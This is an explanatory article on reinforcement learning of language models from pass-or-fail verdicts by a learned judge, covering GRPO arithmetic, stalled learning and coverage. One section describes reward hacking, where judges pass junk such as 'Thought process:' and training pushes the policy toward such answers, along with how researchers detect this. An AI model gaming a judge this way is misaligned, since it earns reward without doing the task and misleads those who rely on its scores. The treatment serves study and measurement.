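# Sparse rewards from a learned judge: when they can train a language model, and what happens when the judge is wrong

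## What is a sparse reward from a learned judge, and how does a model learn from it?

A sparse reward from a learned judge is a single mark, pass or fail, that a grading model gives to an answer from a language model in training. The model in training writes many answers to many prompts, the judge marks each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the passing ones more likely. The marks are the model's only guidance, since it gets no worked solutions.

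This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, comes late in a model's development. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, and then usually trains it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often assign the reward by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write such a program, so developers use a second language model as the judge. This judge makes mistakes, and the training procedure rewards an answer that was wrongly passed as much as one that deserved to pass.

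### One step of training

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and so to every complete answer it could write. This is why the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and the starting policy is the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

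Much current work trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One step of it goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes several complete answers to each prompt. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group.
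3. The judge reads each rollout and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
4. The trainer compares each reward with the average of its group. The result, after some scaling, is the rollout's advantage.
5. The optimiser changes the model's parameters, raising the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowering it for answers with a negative one.

The next step starts from the updated policy, so after a few hundred steps the judge may be scoring answers that the original policy would almost never have produced.

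In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a judge as the only source of reward. Each step used 32 prompts with 8 rollouts apiece, so the judge gave 76,800 verdicts over a 300-step run. It saw the problem, a reference answer and the contents of the policy's final answer box, or the last 1,000 characters of the policy's answer if there was no box. *DeepSeekMath* used much larger groups of 64 rollouts per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes GRPO's need for many samples to the comparison in step 4, where a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it did against the others for the same prompt.

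Clipping is one of two methods that keep a single batch from changing the policy too much. It limits how much changing the probability of any one token can improve the training objective. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, making a token in a rewarded answer more likely stopped improving the objective once the token was 1.28 times as likely as when the policy wrote it.

The KL penalty also limits how much the policy changes. It grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the starting policy, which makes the policy less likely to give up fluent text for reward. The penalty's weight varies between experiments. *DeepSeekMath* sets it to 0.04, and Lyu and colleagues set it to zero.

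### Sparse and dense rewards

The reward in this loop is sparse because it arrives once per answer and, unlike a dense reward, gives no credit for partial progress. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) built both kinds for the same tasks in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. One task was to produce a particular film quotation. The sparse reward was 1 if the output contained the whole quotation and 0 otherwise, with a deduction for rambling. The dense reward was higher the fewer edits were needed to turn the output into the quotation.

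Their other task was a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0; the answer is 117. Under the sparse reward, a rollout that correctly factors the expression into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) but miscounts the pairs gets 0, the same as a page of gibberish. For the dense reward, a model read the working and gave partial credit for any of five intermediate results. Listing such results is feasible for one problem but a lot of work for thousands, and a model that marks individual steps can also make mistakes, which is part of why pass-or-fail rewards remain so common.

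A sparse reward also doesn't indicate which parts of an answer deserve credit. In the standard form of GRPO, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. If the policy makes a mistake halfway through, corrects it and reaches the right result, the update reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Only comparison across many rollouts can separate the steps that help from incidental ones.

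### The arithmetic of a group of eight

GRPO computes the advantage of each rollout as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ from one another.

If the judge passes one of eight rollouts for a prompt, the group's mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, about −0.38. If the judge instead passes six of the eight, the mean rises to 0.75. Because passes are now more common, each passing rollout gets an advantage of only about 0.58, while each of the two failures gets about −1.73.

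| Passes out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

Mroueh (2025) gives the general form in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If a share p of the answers passes, each pass is worth √((1 − p)/p) and each fail is worth −√(p/(1 − p)). Training therefore strongly reinforces passes while they are rare, and penalizes each remaining failure more strongly as passes become common.

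In the top and bottom rows of the table, the eight rollouts all fail or all pass. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. (Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero in these cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) How often a group contains both passes and failures depends on how often the policy succeeds.

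*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) adds up the contributions of the whole group. The resulting update equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that makes the passing answers more likely and the average direction that makes the failing answers more likely. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a group with one pass in eight and 0.5 for an even split. For the same difference in direction, an evenly split group therefore moves the policy further, even though a lone pass gets the largest individual push, 2.65.

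Published numbers do not always match this table, usually because papers use different conventions for the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this choice. Lyu and colleagues use the sample version, which divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root and changes the lone pass's 2.65 to 2.47. Other variants make larger changes. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a lone pass in eight gets 0.875, and DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

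### Where the verdict comes from

The arithmetic is the same no matter who or what assigns the 1 or the 0. Developers choose among several kinds of checker, which go wrong in different ways.

String matching takes the least computation. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, sometimes after standardizing the notation. This suits problems with one short answer, but the check is typically too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a checker that rejects "0.5" because its key says "1/2".

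Unit tests work well for checking code. The checker runs the submitted program on a set of inputs and passes it if the outputs are right. Its typical error is to pass a wrong program because the tests miss the bug.

Neither method works for an essay, a medical explanation or a refusal that should be polite and well reasoned, because there is no key to match and nothing to execute. Mroueh cites deliberative alignment, a safety-training method, as a case where developers used a language model to assess responses during training for this reason. Judges are also used when a key exists but the answers come in too many equivalent forms for a string rule. The judge then only has to decide whether two answers agree, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues.

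A judge gains this flexibility by giving up exactness. It predicts a verdict from reading the answer, so it can score plausibility instead of correctness, a problem described in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026). Gupta and Joshi find that model-based checkers lean towards accepting answers, though not universally, and that some judges will approve a response that is just a single colon. A stronger judge might do better, but training requires tens of thousands of verdicts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) note that the cost of a state-of-the-art model can push developers towards smaller ones with more systematic flaws.

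### When the verdict is wrong

A judge errs when its verdict differs from the true reward, which is the verdict the designer intends. Gupta and Joshi observe that defining the true reward involves a choice. A judge that passes a correct answer reached through a flawed derivation is wrong if the designer wants sound reasoning, but right if the designer cares only about the final answer.

A reward error is any case where the judge's verdict and the true reward differ. There are two rates to keep track of:

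- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.
- The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.

A judge that accepts 5 out of 100 wrong answers and rejects 2 out of 20 correct ones has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. A single accuracy figure would combine these errors, which affect the policy differently. A false positive makes a wrong answer more likely, while a false negative withholds credit from a correct answer or makes it less likely.

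In the earlier group of eight rollouts, seven could be real but failed attempts at a hard problem, while the eighth contains only the words "Thought process:". Some judges accept that string as a correct answer. If this judge does, the eighth rollout receives an advantage of 2.65, the same as a correct solution would have received in its place.

So far this is only a reward error. It may lead to reward hacking, in which training moves the policy towards answers that earn reward through the judge's errors and away from doing the task. Despite the name, this doesn't require the policy to plan to exploit the judge. The policy happens to write an answer, the judge passes it, and the optimiser makes that answer more likely.

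Lyu and colleagues track the share of test outputs that follow a known bad pattern and are wrong, but that the judge accepts anyway. They count the pattern as exploited only when that share rises at least five percentage points above its level at the start of training and is still there at the next evaluation. Mistakes the judge was already making at the start therefore do not count as hacking.

To see the difference, researchers need a second set of scores that the policy never receives. Egashira and colleagues track the average reward from both an imperfect checker and a perfect one throughout each run. If both averages rise, the policy is getting better at the task. If only the imperfect checker's average rises, the policy is learning to get higher rewards without getting better at the task. Lyu and colleagues likewise withheld a rule-based checker's scores from the policy. That checker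 agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were all correct answers that the policy had failed to put in a box.

Trusted automatic checkers exist mainly for mathematics, code and similar tasks, where a learned judge is least needed. Much of the careful evidence about judges therefore comes from these tasks, and applying it to essays or medical advice takes an extra step of inference.

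### The two conditions for learning

Mroueh's analysis of GRPO shows what the loop depends on. In an idealised version, with a KL penalty, no clipping and perfect optimisation at every round, the odds that the policy passes after a round are

new odds = starting odds × exp(1/(β × s))

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and s is the standard deviation of the rewards under the previous round's policy, with a small constant added for stability. The multiplier is always greater than one, so the policy ends up passing more often than it did at the start.

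But multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. Real training also works from a handful of samples, so it cannot reinforce a success that never appears in a group, even if the model could have produced it. Tuyls and colleagues state that common algorithms such as GRPO make no progress if the starting model almost never produces rewarded answers. The first condition, then, is that the policy must already produce successes often enough for training to sample them.

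The second condition is that the judge must correctly score the answers the policy actually writes. "Passing" in the formula means getting a 1 from the judge, and the derivation holds for any rule that assigns ones and zeros. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. A judge's record on a fixed set of test answers is only indirect evidence that it meets this condition, because the policy's answers change during training.

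## Why does learning stall when the model almost never succeeds?

When passes are rare, every rollout fails in nearly every group, and those groups give GRPO no signal. The run keeps using computing time while the policy hardly changes.

Learning stalls for two reasons. First, the model may not write a passing answer in the few attempts it gets. Second, even with unlimited attempts, the push towards a passing answer would be weak, because it shrinks with that answer's probability.

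### The chance of a mixed group

Let p be the probability that the judge passes one rollout for a given prompt, and let G be the number of rollouts in a group. The rollouts are independent draws from the same policy, so all G of them pass with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Every other group contains at least one pass and one failure, which gives

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

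With p = 0.1 and G = 8, the chance of eight failures is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, and the chance of eight passes is negligible. About 57% of groups are therefore mixed.

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

When the pass rate p is far below 1/G, where G is the group size, the chance that a group is mixed (contains both passes and failures) is close to G × p. A larger group is more likely to be mixed, but it needs proportionally more rollouts. At p = 0.01, a single group of 64 is mixed 47% of the time, while the same 64 rollouts split evenly over eight prompts give an average of 0.62 mixed groups. Both arrangements average the same number of passes per rollout.

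Lyu and colleagues' 300-step run contained 9,600 groups of eight rollouts. If every prompt had a pass rate of one in a thousand, about 77 of those groups would contain both successes and failures, or about one every four steps. If the pass rate were one in a million, there would be a 93% chance that all 76,800 rollouts failed.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) sets a warning threshold at the pass rate where half the groups are unanimous, which is 8.3% for groups of eight. *DRIFT* (2026) is stricter and requires at least 80% of a problem's groups to be mixed for it to get full-strength GRPO updates. With groups of eight, that would mean a pass rate between about 18% and 82%.

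These thresholds apply to each prompt separately, so an average pass rate can be misleading. If a policy passes 10% of the time on every prompt, 57% of its groups are mixed. If it always passes on one prompt in ten and never on the others, its average pass rate is the same, but none of its groups are mixed.

Aphale and Liu saw a code model cross their threshold during training. It was a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family that had already gone through long supervised fine-tuning. In one run, its average pass rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. Its pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten sampled answers is correct, fell from 0.53 to 0.18 and recovered to only 0.33 by step 400. Aphale and Liu attribute this to the loss of mixed groups, but the resulting lack of signal more easily explains why a model would stop improving than why it would get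 worse. For the decline, they point to leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay (which shrinks parameters), though they did not test these separately.

### How often real groups are unanimous

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems, each with the results of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They found that 44% of the problems would give GRPO no signal with groups of eight, and 17% still would with groups of 64. They also drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts and got 43%, so the formula describes real rollouts well.

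Some of the missing learning signal comes from problems that are too easy. Llama solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. Bay and Yearick assume that neither set can provide a signal at any group size, but this is too strong for the hard problems. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row, so some of the 4.0% are probably solvable at rates too low to show up reliably in 64 attempts.

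The problem can be worse during a training run than in this snapshot. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on mathematics and found that unanimous groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch. The share was highest at the start, when the model often failed every attempt, and near the end, when it often passed every attempt. Generating rollouts took about half the time of a training step, so these groups wasted considerable time.

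*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems where a group almost never contains a pass. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts.

It is harder to show how much unanimous groups hold a model back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO at several checkpoints and finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance. But a weaker model fails more problems by definition, so this correlation would appear even if unanimous groups did no harm.

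### A toy model with two answers

Suppose the policy can give only two answers to a prompt, a good one that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0. A single parameter θ sets the probability of the good answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This is an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p), so changing θ hardly changes p when p is near 0. The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001.

The average reward in this model is simply p. Plain policy gradient, which has no division by the standard deviation, moves θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward, so θ changes at a rate of p(1 − p). To find how fast p itself changes, multiply by the slope of the curve again:

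rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = (p(1 − p))²

Learning is slow for two reasons when the good answer is rare. The good answer contributes to the update only as often as the policy gives it, and the resulting change in θ has little effect on p. When p is small, it grows at a rate close to p², so escaping this region takes time of order 1/p.

Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), makes the update larger when passes are rare. The rate becomes (p(1 − p))^(3/2) and the escape time about 2/√p. Solving both equations exactly gives the time to reach p = 0.5:

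| Starting p | Plain policy gradient | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 200 |

The units depend on the learning rate, so the useful comparison is how quickly each column grows. A tenfold drop in the starting probability makes plain policy gradient about ten times slower, but the divided version only about three times slower.

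Both columns assume unlimited sampling, which would give the optimiser the exact value of p at every step, but real groups are small. Bay and Yearick calculate that at p = 0.05, a group of eight produces on average only 54% of the update that unlimited sampling would give. At p = 0.001, their formula gives about 8%.

The measured pass rate in a group of eight can't fall between zero and one in eight. When the true pass rate p is far below one in eight, the group nearly always contains no passes, so there is no update. For groups of size G, when p is well below 1/G, the average update is proportional to p instead of √p, and the escape time is again of order 1/p, though with a smaller constant. Starting from 0.001 and following the average update for groups of eight, the escape takes nearly 400 units instead of 63. GRPO's division gives a rare pass more weight only after the policy has sampled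 it.

The division still helps in a simulation with finite groups. Bay and Yearick gave each of 6,000 simulated prompts its own version of this toy policy, with starting pass rates taken from Big-Math, and trained the policies for 150 steps with groups of eight. The hardest quarter of prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so practice on easier prompts may raise the pass rate on a hard one. Neither the equations nor the simulation accounts for this effect.

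A language model can also give far more than two answers. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses the general case, in which each answer has its own score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under plain policy gradient, an answer's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (here its reward minus the policy's average reward). A rare answer's score therefore rises slowly, even if that answer is the best one.

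In one example, three answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is 0.149. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. That rate is 0.01 × 0.851, or 0.0085, for the best answer and 0.05 × 0.751, or 0.038, for the second-best, which gains faster because it is more common. Plain policy gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape this trap, even with exact gradients. Under a pass-or-fail reward, two passing answers have the same advantage, so the more common one gains faster.

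### The vanishing-gradient theorem

The link between identical rewards and slow learning is older than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version for language models and a reward between −1 and 1. For a prompt x, let V(x) be the policy's average reward. The theorem limits the size of the gradient of V(x), which is the direction and strength of the push that increases the reward:

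size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × STD^(2/3)

L is the length of the output in tokens. γ measures how much a small change in the parameters can affect the network's scores for the next token. STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the answers the policy might give to x. If nearly all of those answers earn the same reward, even a very low one, STD is close to zero and so is the gradient.

With a pass-or-fail reward, STD is √(p(1 − p)), so for small p the theorem's limit on the gradient shrinks like the cube root of p. A thousandfold drop in p lowers the limit only tenfold. The gradient in the toy model shrinks much faster, in proportion to p, so the problem there is worse than the theorem implies. But the theorem applies to any network that uses softmax and any bounded reward.

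Razin and colleagues extended the result to PPO, the most widely used reinforcement learning method for language models at the time. The result does not carry over directly to GRPO, because dividing the limit by the standard deviation leaves a quantity that no longer shrinks. For pass-or-fail rewards, however, Bay and Yearick's identity shows that GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so the update still shrinks as the standard deviation does.

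The same team looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small early models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. One was NarrativeQA, where the model has to answer a question about a passage. Before fine-tuning, the model often continued the passage instead, and every continuation scored about equally badly. Across the training prompts, the initial standard deviation of the reward correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed the reward. The correlation was 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't have to find good answers by sampling.

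Poor sampling could also have caused this pattern, so Razin and colleagues removed sampling by using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. In the second stage, only one label earned a reward, and for some examples it was a label the first stage had left out. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/STD², which for a pass-or-fail reward is again order 1/p, while supervised fine-tuning needs only about log(1/STD).

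On NarrativeQA, the default reinforcement learning run earned an average training reward of 0.10. Razin and colleagues tried higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures (which make the policy's choices more random) and a bonus for randomness, but none of these did better. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54, and fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled examples for 40% of the steps kept 96% of that reward.

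These models are tiny by current standards, and none of the experiments used a reward model trained on human feedback. The theorem has stayed more relevant than the benchmark results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) builds on it to show that if a reward model gives a starting policy's answers nearly equal scores, the true reward also rises slowly. A more accurate reward model is therefore not always better for training. Even a flawless judge gives GRPO no signal when every answer fails, though the same judge may work well with a policy that sometimes succeeds.

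### Changing the starting probability on purpose

In most comparisons, strong and weak starting models differ in many ways at once. In August 2026, Clay and colleagues, mainly at the University of Washington, tried to isolate one difference by changing how likely a model was to produce a chosen target before reinforcement learning began.

The film quotation experiment used three versions of each of four Qwen models. One version was unmodified. The raised version was fine-tuned on film quotations. The target quotation made up 20% of the examples, and the other 80% were random quotations, included so that the model would not forget everything else. The suppressed version was trained with the objective reversed on the target, to make it as unlikely as possible. All three versions were then trained with the sparse reward, and the experiment measured how often each produced the target in 10,000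 samples.

| Model | Raised: before → after | Unmodified: before → after | Suppressed: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Every version that started with a success rate of 8% or more ended above 90%, while every version that started at 0% stayed at 0%. Model size did not make up for a starting rate of 0%. Without fine-tuning, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, never produced the quotation and learned nothing, while the smallest model learned it well after fine-tuning had raised its starting rate.

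The middle cases show the stall most clearly. Unmodified Qwen2-7B's reward stayed on a plateau for about 40 steps, then rose quickly. At its starting rate of 3.5%, a group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures about one time in four. At Qwen3-1.7B's 0.5%, that would happen about one time in 26. Clay and colleagues describe the Qwen3-1.7B run as a complete failure and report a reward curve that stayed flat at zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.0% in their own table.

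They take the results as support for the coverage principle, the idea that pretraining prepares a model for reinforcement learning by giving good answers enough probability. The comparison within each model supports this principle well for this task. The results don't establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%, because the two unmodified models with those success rates also differ in size and generation. A measured rate of 0%, with no successes in 10,000 samples, is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.03%.

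### One competition problem, with and without partial credit

Clay and colleagues used the same design to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the problem about pairs of whole numbers, which comes from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They compared the sparse reward with the dense one and estimated each success rate from 128 samples.

| Training | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
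|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The unmodified model went from 5 correct answers out of 128 to 13 with the sparse reward, a gain close to what chance could produce. It reached 118 with the dense reward, which gave partial credit. The optimiser could then learn from differences in score between rollouts, even in groups where none had the right answer.

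Clay and colleagues attribute the sparse run's failure to the rarity of complete solutions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-7B started from almost the same rate on the quotation, 3.5%, and reached 99.9%. One possible reason is that each successful quotation contains the same words, so every pass reinforces the same tokens. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem vary, and some reach the right number through bad reasoning. The experiment did not test this, but it suggests that we can't predict the outcome from the starting pass rate without also knowing what the passing answers have in common.

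Building the dense reward also took a lot of knowledge about this one problem. A judge with 32 billion parameters awarded 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for the five intermediate results, in the order a solution would reach them. Later results earned more so that the policy would not learn to stop at the early ones. A correct final answer earned 1. Clay and colleagues also gave 0.6 for the answer 118, which they knew was the typical near miss. The two families of solutions contain 67 and 51 pairs, and adding these numbers counts (0, 0) twice. They also subtracted 0.3 for reasoning that went in circles and 0.5 for leaving out the answer box.

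Training and testing used the same problem, so the 92.2% measures only how well the model learned that problem. Partial credit was less effective on the quotation task, where the dense reward counted edits. With it, unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0%, and Qwen3-8B stayed at 0%.

The suppressed model's result on the competition problem further complicates the case for partial credit. Under the dense reward, its average score rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer in the final test. A rollout that gives the near-miss answer 118 also scores exactly 0.6, so the average alone cannot show whether the model was relearning the intermediate steps, as Clay and colleagues interpret it, or had learned to answer 118.

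## What makes a starting model good enough for sparse rewards?

A starting model is good enough for sparse rewards if it already produces passing answers often enough for training to find them. Researchers call this property coverage. Since 2025, they have shown that in the worst case, the number of answers a trainer has to sample grows in inverse proportion to the starting probability of a passing one.

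### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by comparing two policies. One is the starting policy, π_ref. The other, π*, is the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty of weight β. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between them over all prompts x and answers y:

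C = max of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

A large coefficient means that the best policy relies on an answer that the starting policy rarely gives.

Suppose a prompt has one good answer, which earns a reward of 1, and the starting policy gives it with probability 1/1,000. With almost no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the good answer, so C is 1 divided by 1/1,000, or 1,000. This is also the average number of samples it takes to see the good answer once. A thousand samples have a 63% chance of containing it, and 3,000 have a 95% chance.

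A heavier KL penalty lowers the coefficient C only because it makes the best penalised policy give the good answer less often. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces C from 957 to 129, but it also reduces how often that policy gives the good answer from 96% to 13%.

The ratio is 1,000 whether the 1/1,000 belongs to one answer or is split among a thousand answers with a probability of one in a million each, because the best policy also divides its probability among them. For a pass-or-fail reward and a light penalty, the coefficient is therefore 1 divided by the pass rate on the hardest prompt.

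### Why better algorithms don't remove the sampling cost

In the framework of Foster and colleagues, an algorithm can find answers only by sampling them, either from the starting policy or from any other policy in a family that reweights the starting policy using d numerical features of each answer. The framework counts the answers sampled separately from the rewards requested.

Their lower bound leaves two options for an algorithm that has to work on every problem of this kind. It can request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is hopeless for text. Otherwise, with rewards between 0 and 1, it has to draw a number of samples of at least the order of

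min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C)

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. An algorithm could try to guess a policy that favours this answer, but only a nearly correct guess helps, and the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with d, which gives the first term. The second term arises because the KL penalty limits how large C can be. When both terms are large, the most efficient remaining method is to sample the starting policy about C times until the good answer appears.

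The bound applies to the number of sampled answers, and an algorithm can need far fewer verdicts. Foster and colleagues' method, SpannerSampling, first samples many pairs of answers, then requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already seen. The number of rewards it needs depends on d and not on C, although the number of samples still grows with C. This could save a lot of money if the judge is expensive, but the method needs features that identify the informative answers. The GRPO loop has no such filter and sends every rollout to the judge.

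In the hidden-answer problem, failed attempts give almost no information about which answer is correct. Real tasks are often easier, because a model that practises on simple problems may get better at hard ones. The coefficient therefore poorly predicts how long a particular run will take, but it does rule out a general algorithm that makes coverage irrelevant.

### From one prompt to a whole training set

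In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse policy gradient for a model that writes answers of N tokens, choosing each from k possibilities. They assume that every prompt has exactly one correct answer, and that an ideal set of parameters would separate the correct next token from the others by a margin γ.

If the starting model gives the correct answer likelihood α, then reducing the error to ε takes about

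(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of finding the correct answer and the second is the cost of making it reliable. With α = 1/1,000 and a target error of 1%, they add up to 1,100, before the margin factor.

To achieve this sum, the algorithm first samples an answer from the current policy. If that answer fails, it samples repeatedly from a mixture of the starting policy and random tokens until an answer passes or it reaches a limit. A simpler version samples only once per prompt, always from the mixture, and its total is the product of the two terms instead of the sum, or 100,000 in the example.

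A training set contains prompts with many different values of α, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define a likelihood quantile. This is the likelihood of a correct answer from the starting model below which a share ε of the prompts fall. Training can reach an average error of ε without learning that worst share, but it has to learn the rest, so the number of attempts needed is about 1 divided by the quantile. If the model has practically no chance on 5% of prompts, getting the error down to 10% may take few attempts, while getting it below 5% takes a prohibitive number. The coverage coefficient can't express this difference, since a single impossible prompt makes it enormous.

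The amount of training required becomes prohibitive because of answer length. If an answer has N tokens, each with k possible values, a model that does no better than random tokens has a 1/k^N likelihood of producing the correct one. In one of the paper's synthetic tasks, k is 32 and N is 128, so this likelihood is about 10^−193. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, the training required grows exponentially with answer length for any algorithm that learns from outcome rewards. Better pre-training saves few labelled examples in their worst case, because lifting the quantile above the random level takes about as many as reaching the target error by supervised training alone.

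Step-level rewards make the search easier. If a checker confirms after each token that the answer is still correct so far, the model only has to find one correct token at a time. The number of tries then grows like N × k, or 4,096 in the example, instead of k^N. The starting model still needs some chance of adding a correct token to a correct partial answer, but this is much easier than getting the whole answer right at once.

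In the synthetic experiment, the starting model gave the correct answer a likelihood below 10^−12 on 4 of 32 kinds of prompt. Training then ran for 4,000 steps with 1,024 answers per step, or about 4.1 million answers in total. The likelihood on those four kinds stayed at zero with outcome rewards, while their average rose with step-level rewards. The result with outcome rewards is expected, because at the starting likelihood, even 4.1 million attempts at one of these prompts would have had at most about a four-in-a-million chance of producing a correct answer.

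These results describe a linear model with fixed features and a checker that never makes mistakes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave noisy settings and learned step-level rewards as open problems, so their formula doesn't give a budget for training with a learned judge. It is more useful as a reason to measure the distribution of pass rates across prompts.

### Why pre-training loss is a poor guide

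Pre-training loss (cross-entropy) measures how well a model predicts the next token, and developers track it throughout pre-training. The model with the lowest loss is often not the best one to start from, and *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

They define a coverage profile. Draw an answer y from a reference distribution π, such as the distribution behind the training data, and compare its probability there with its probability under the model, π̂:

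Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) is at least N

Cov_N is the share of reference answers that the model produces at least N times less often than the reference distribution does, so lower is better. If the reference answers are good, Cov_N is also roughly how far the model falls short when it writes N answers and a checker picks the best.

The loss depends on the average logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can hide a small number of disastrous cases. Take two models and a set of prompts with one correct answer each:

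| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 1/2 on every prompt | 1 on 95% of prompts, 1/10,000 on the rest |
| Average loss | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Cov_100 | 0 | 5% |
| Mixed groups of eight | 99.2% | 0.004% |

Model B has the lower loss and is right far more often now. But in almost all of its groups, every answer gets the same reward, so GRPO gets almost no training signal from them, while it could bring Model A's accuracy close to 100%.

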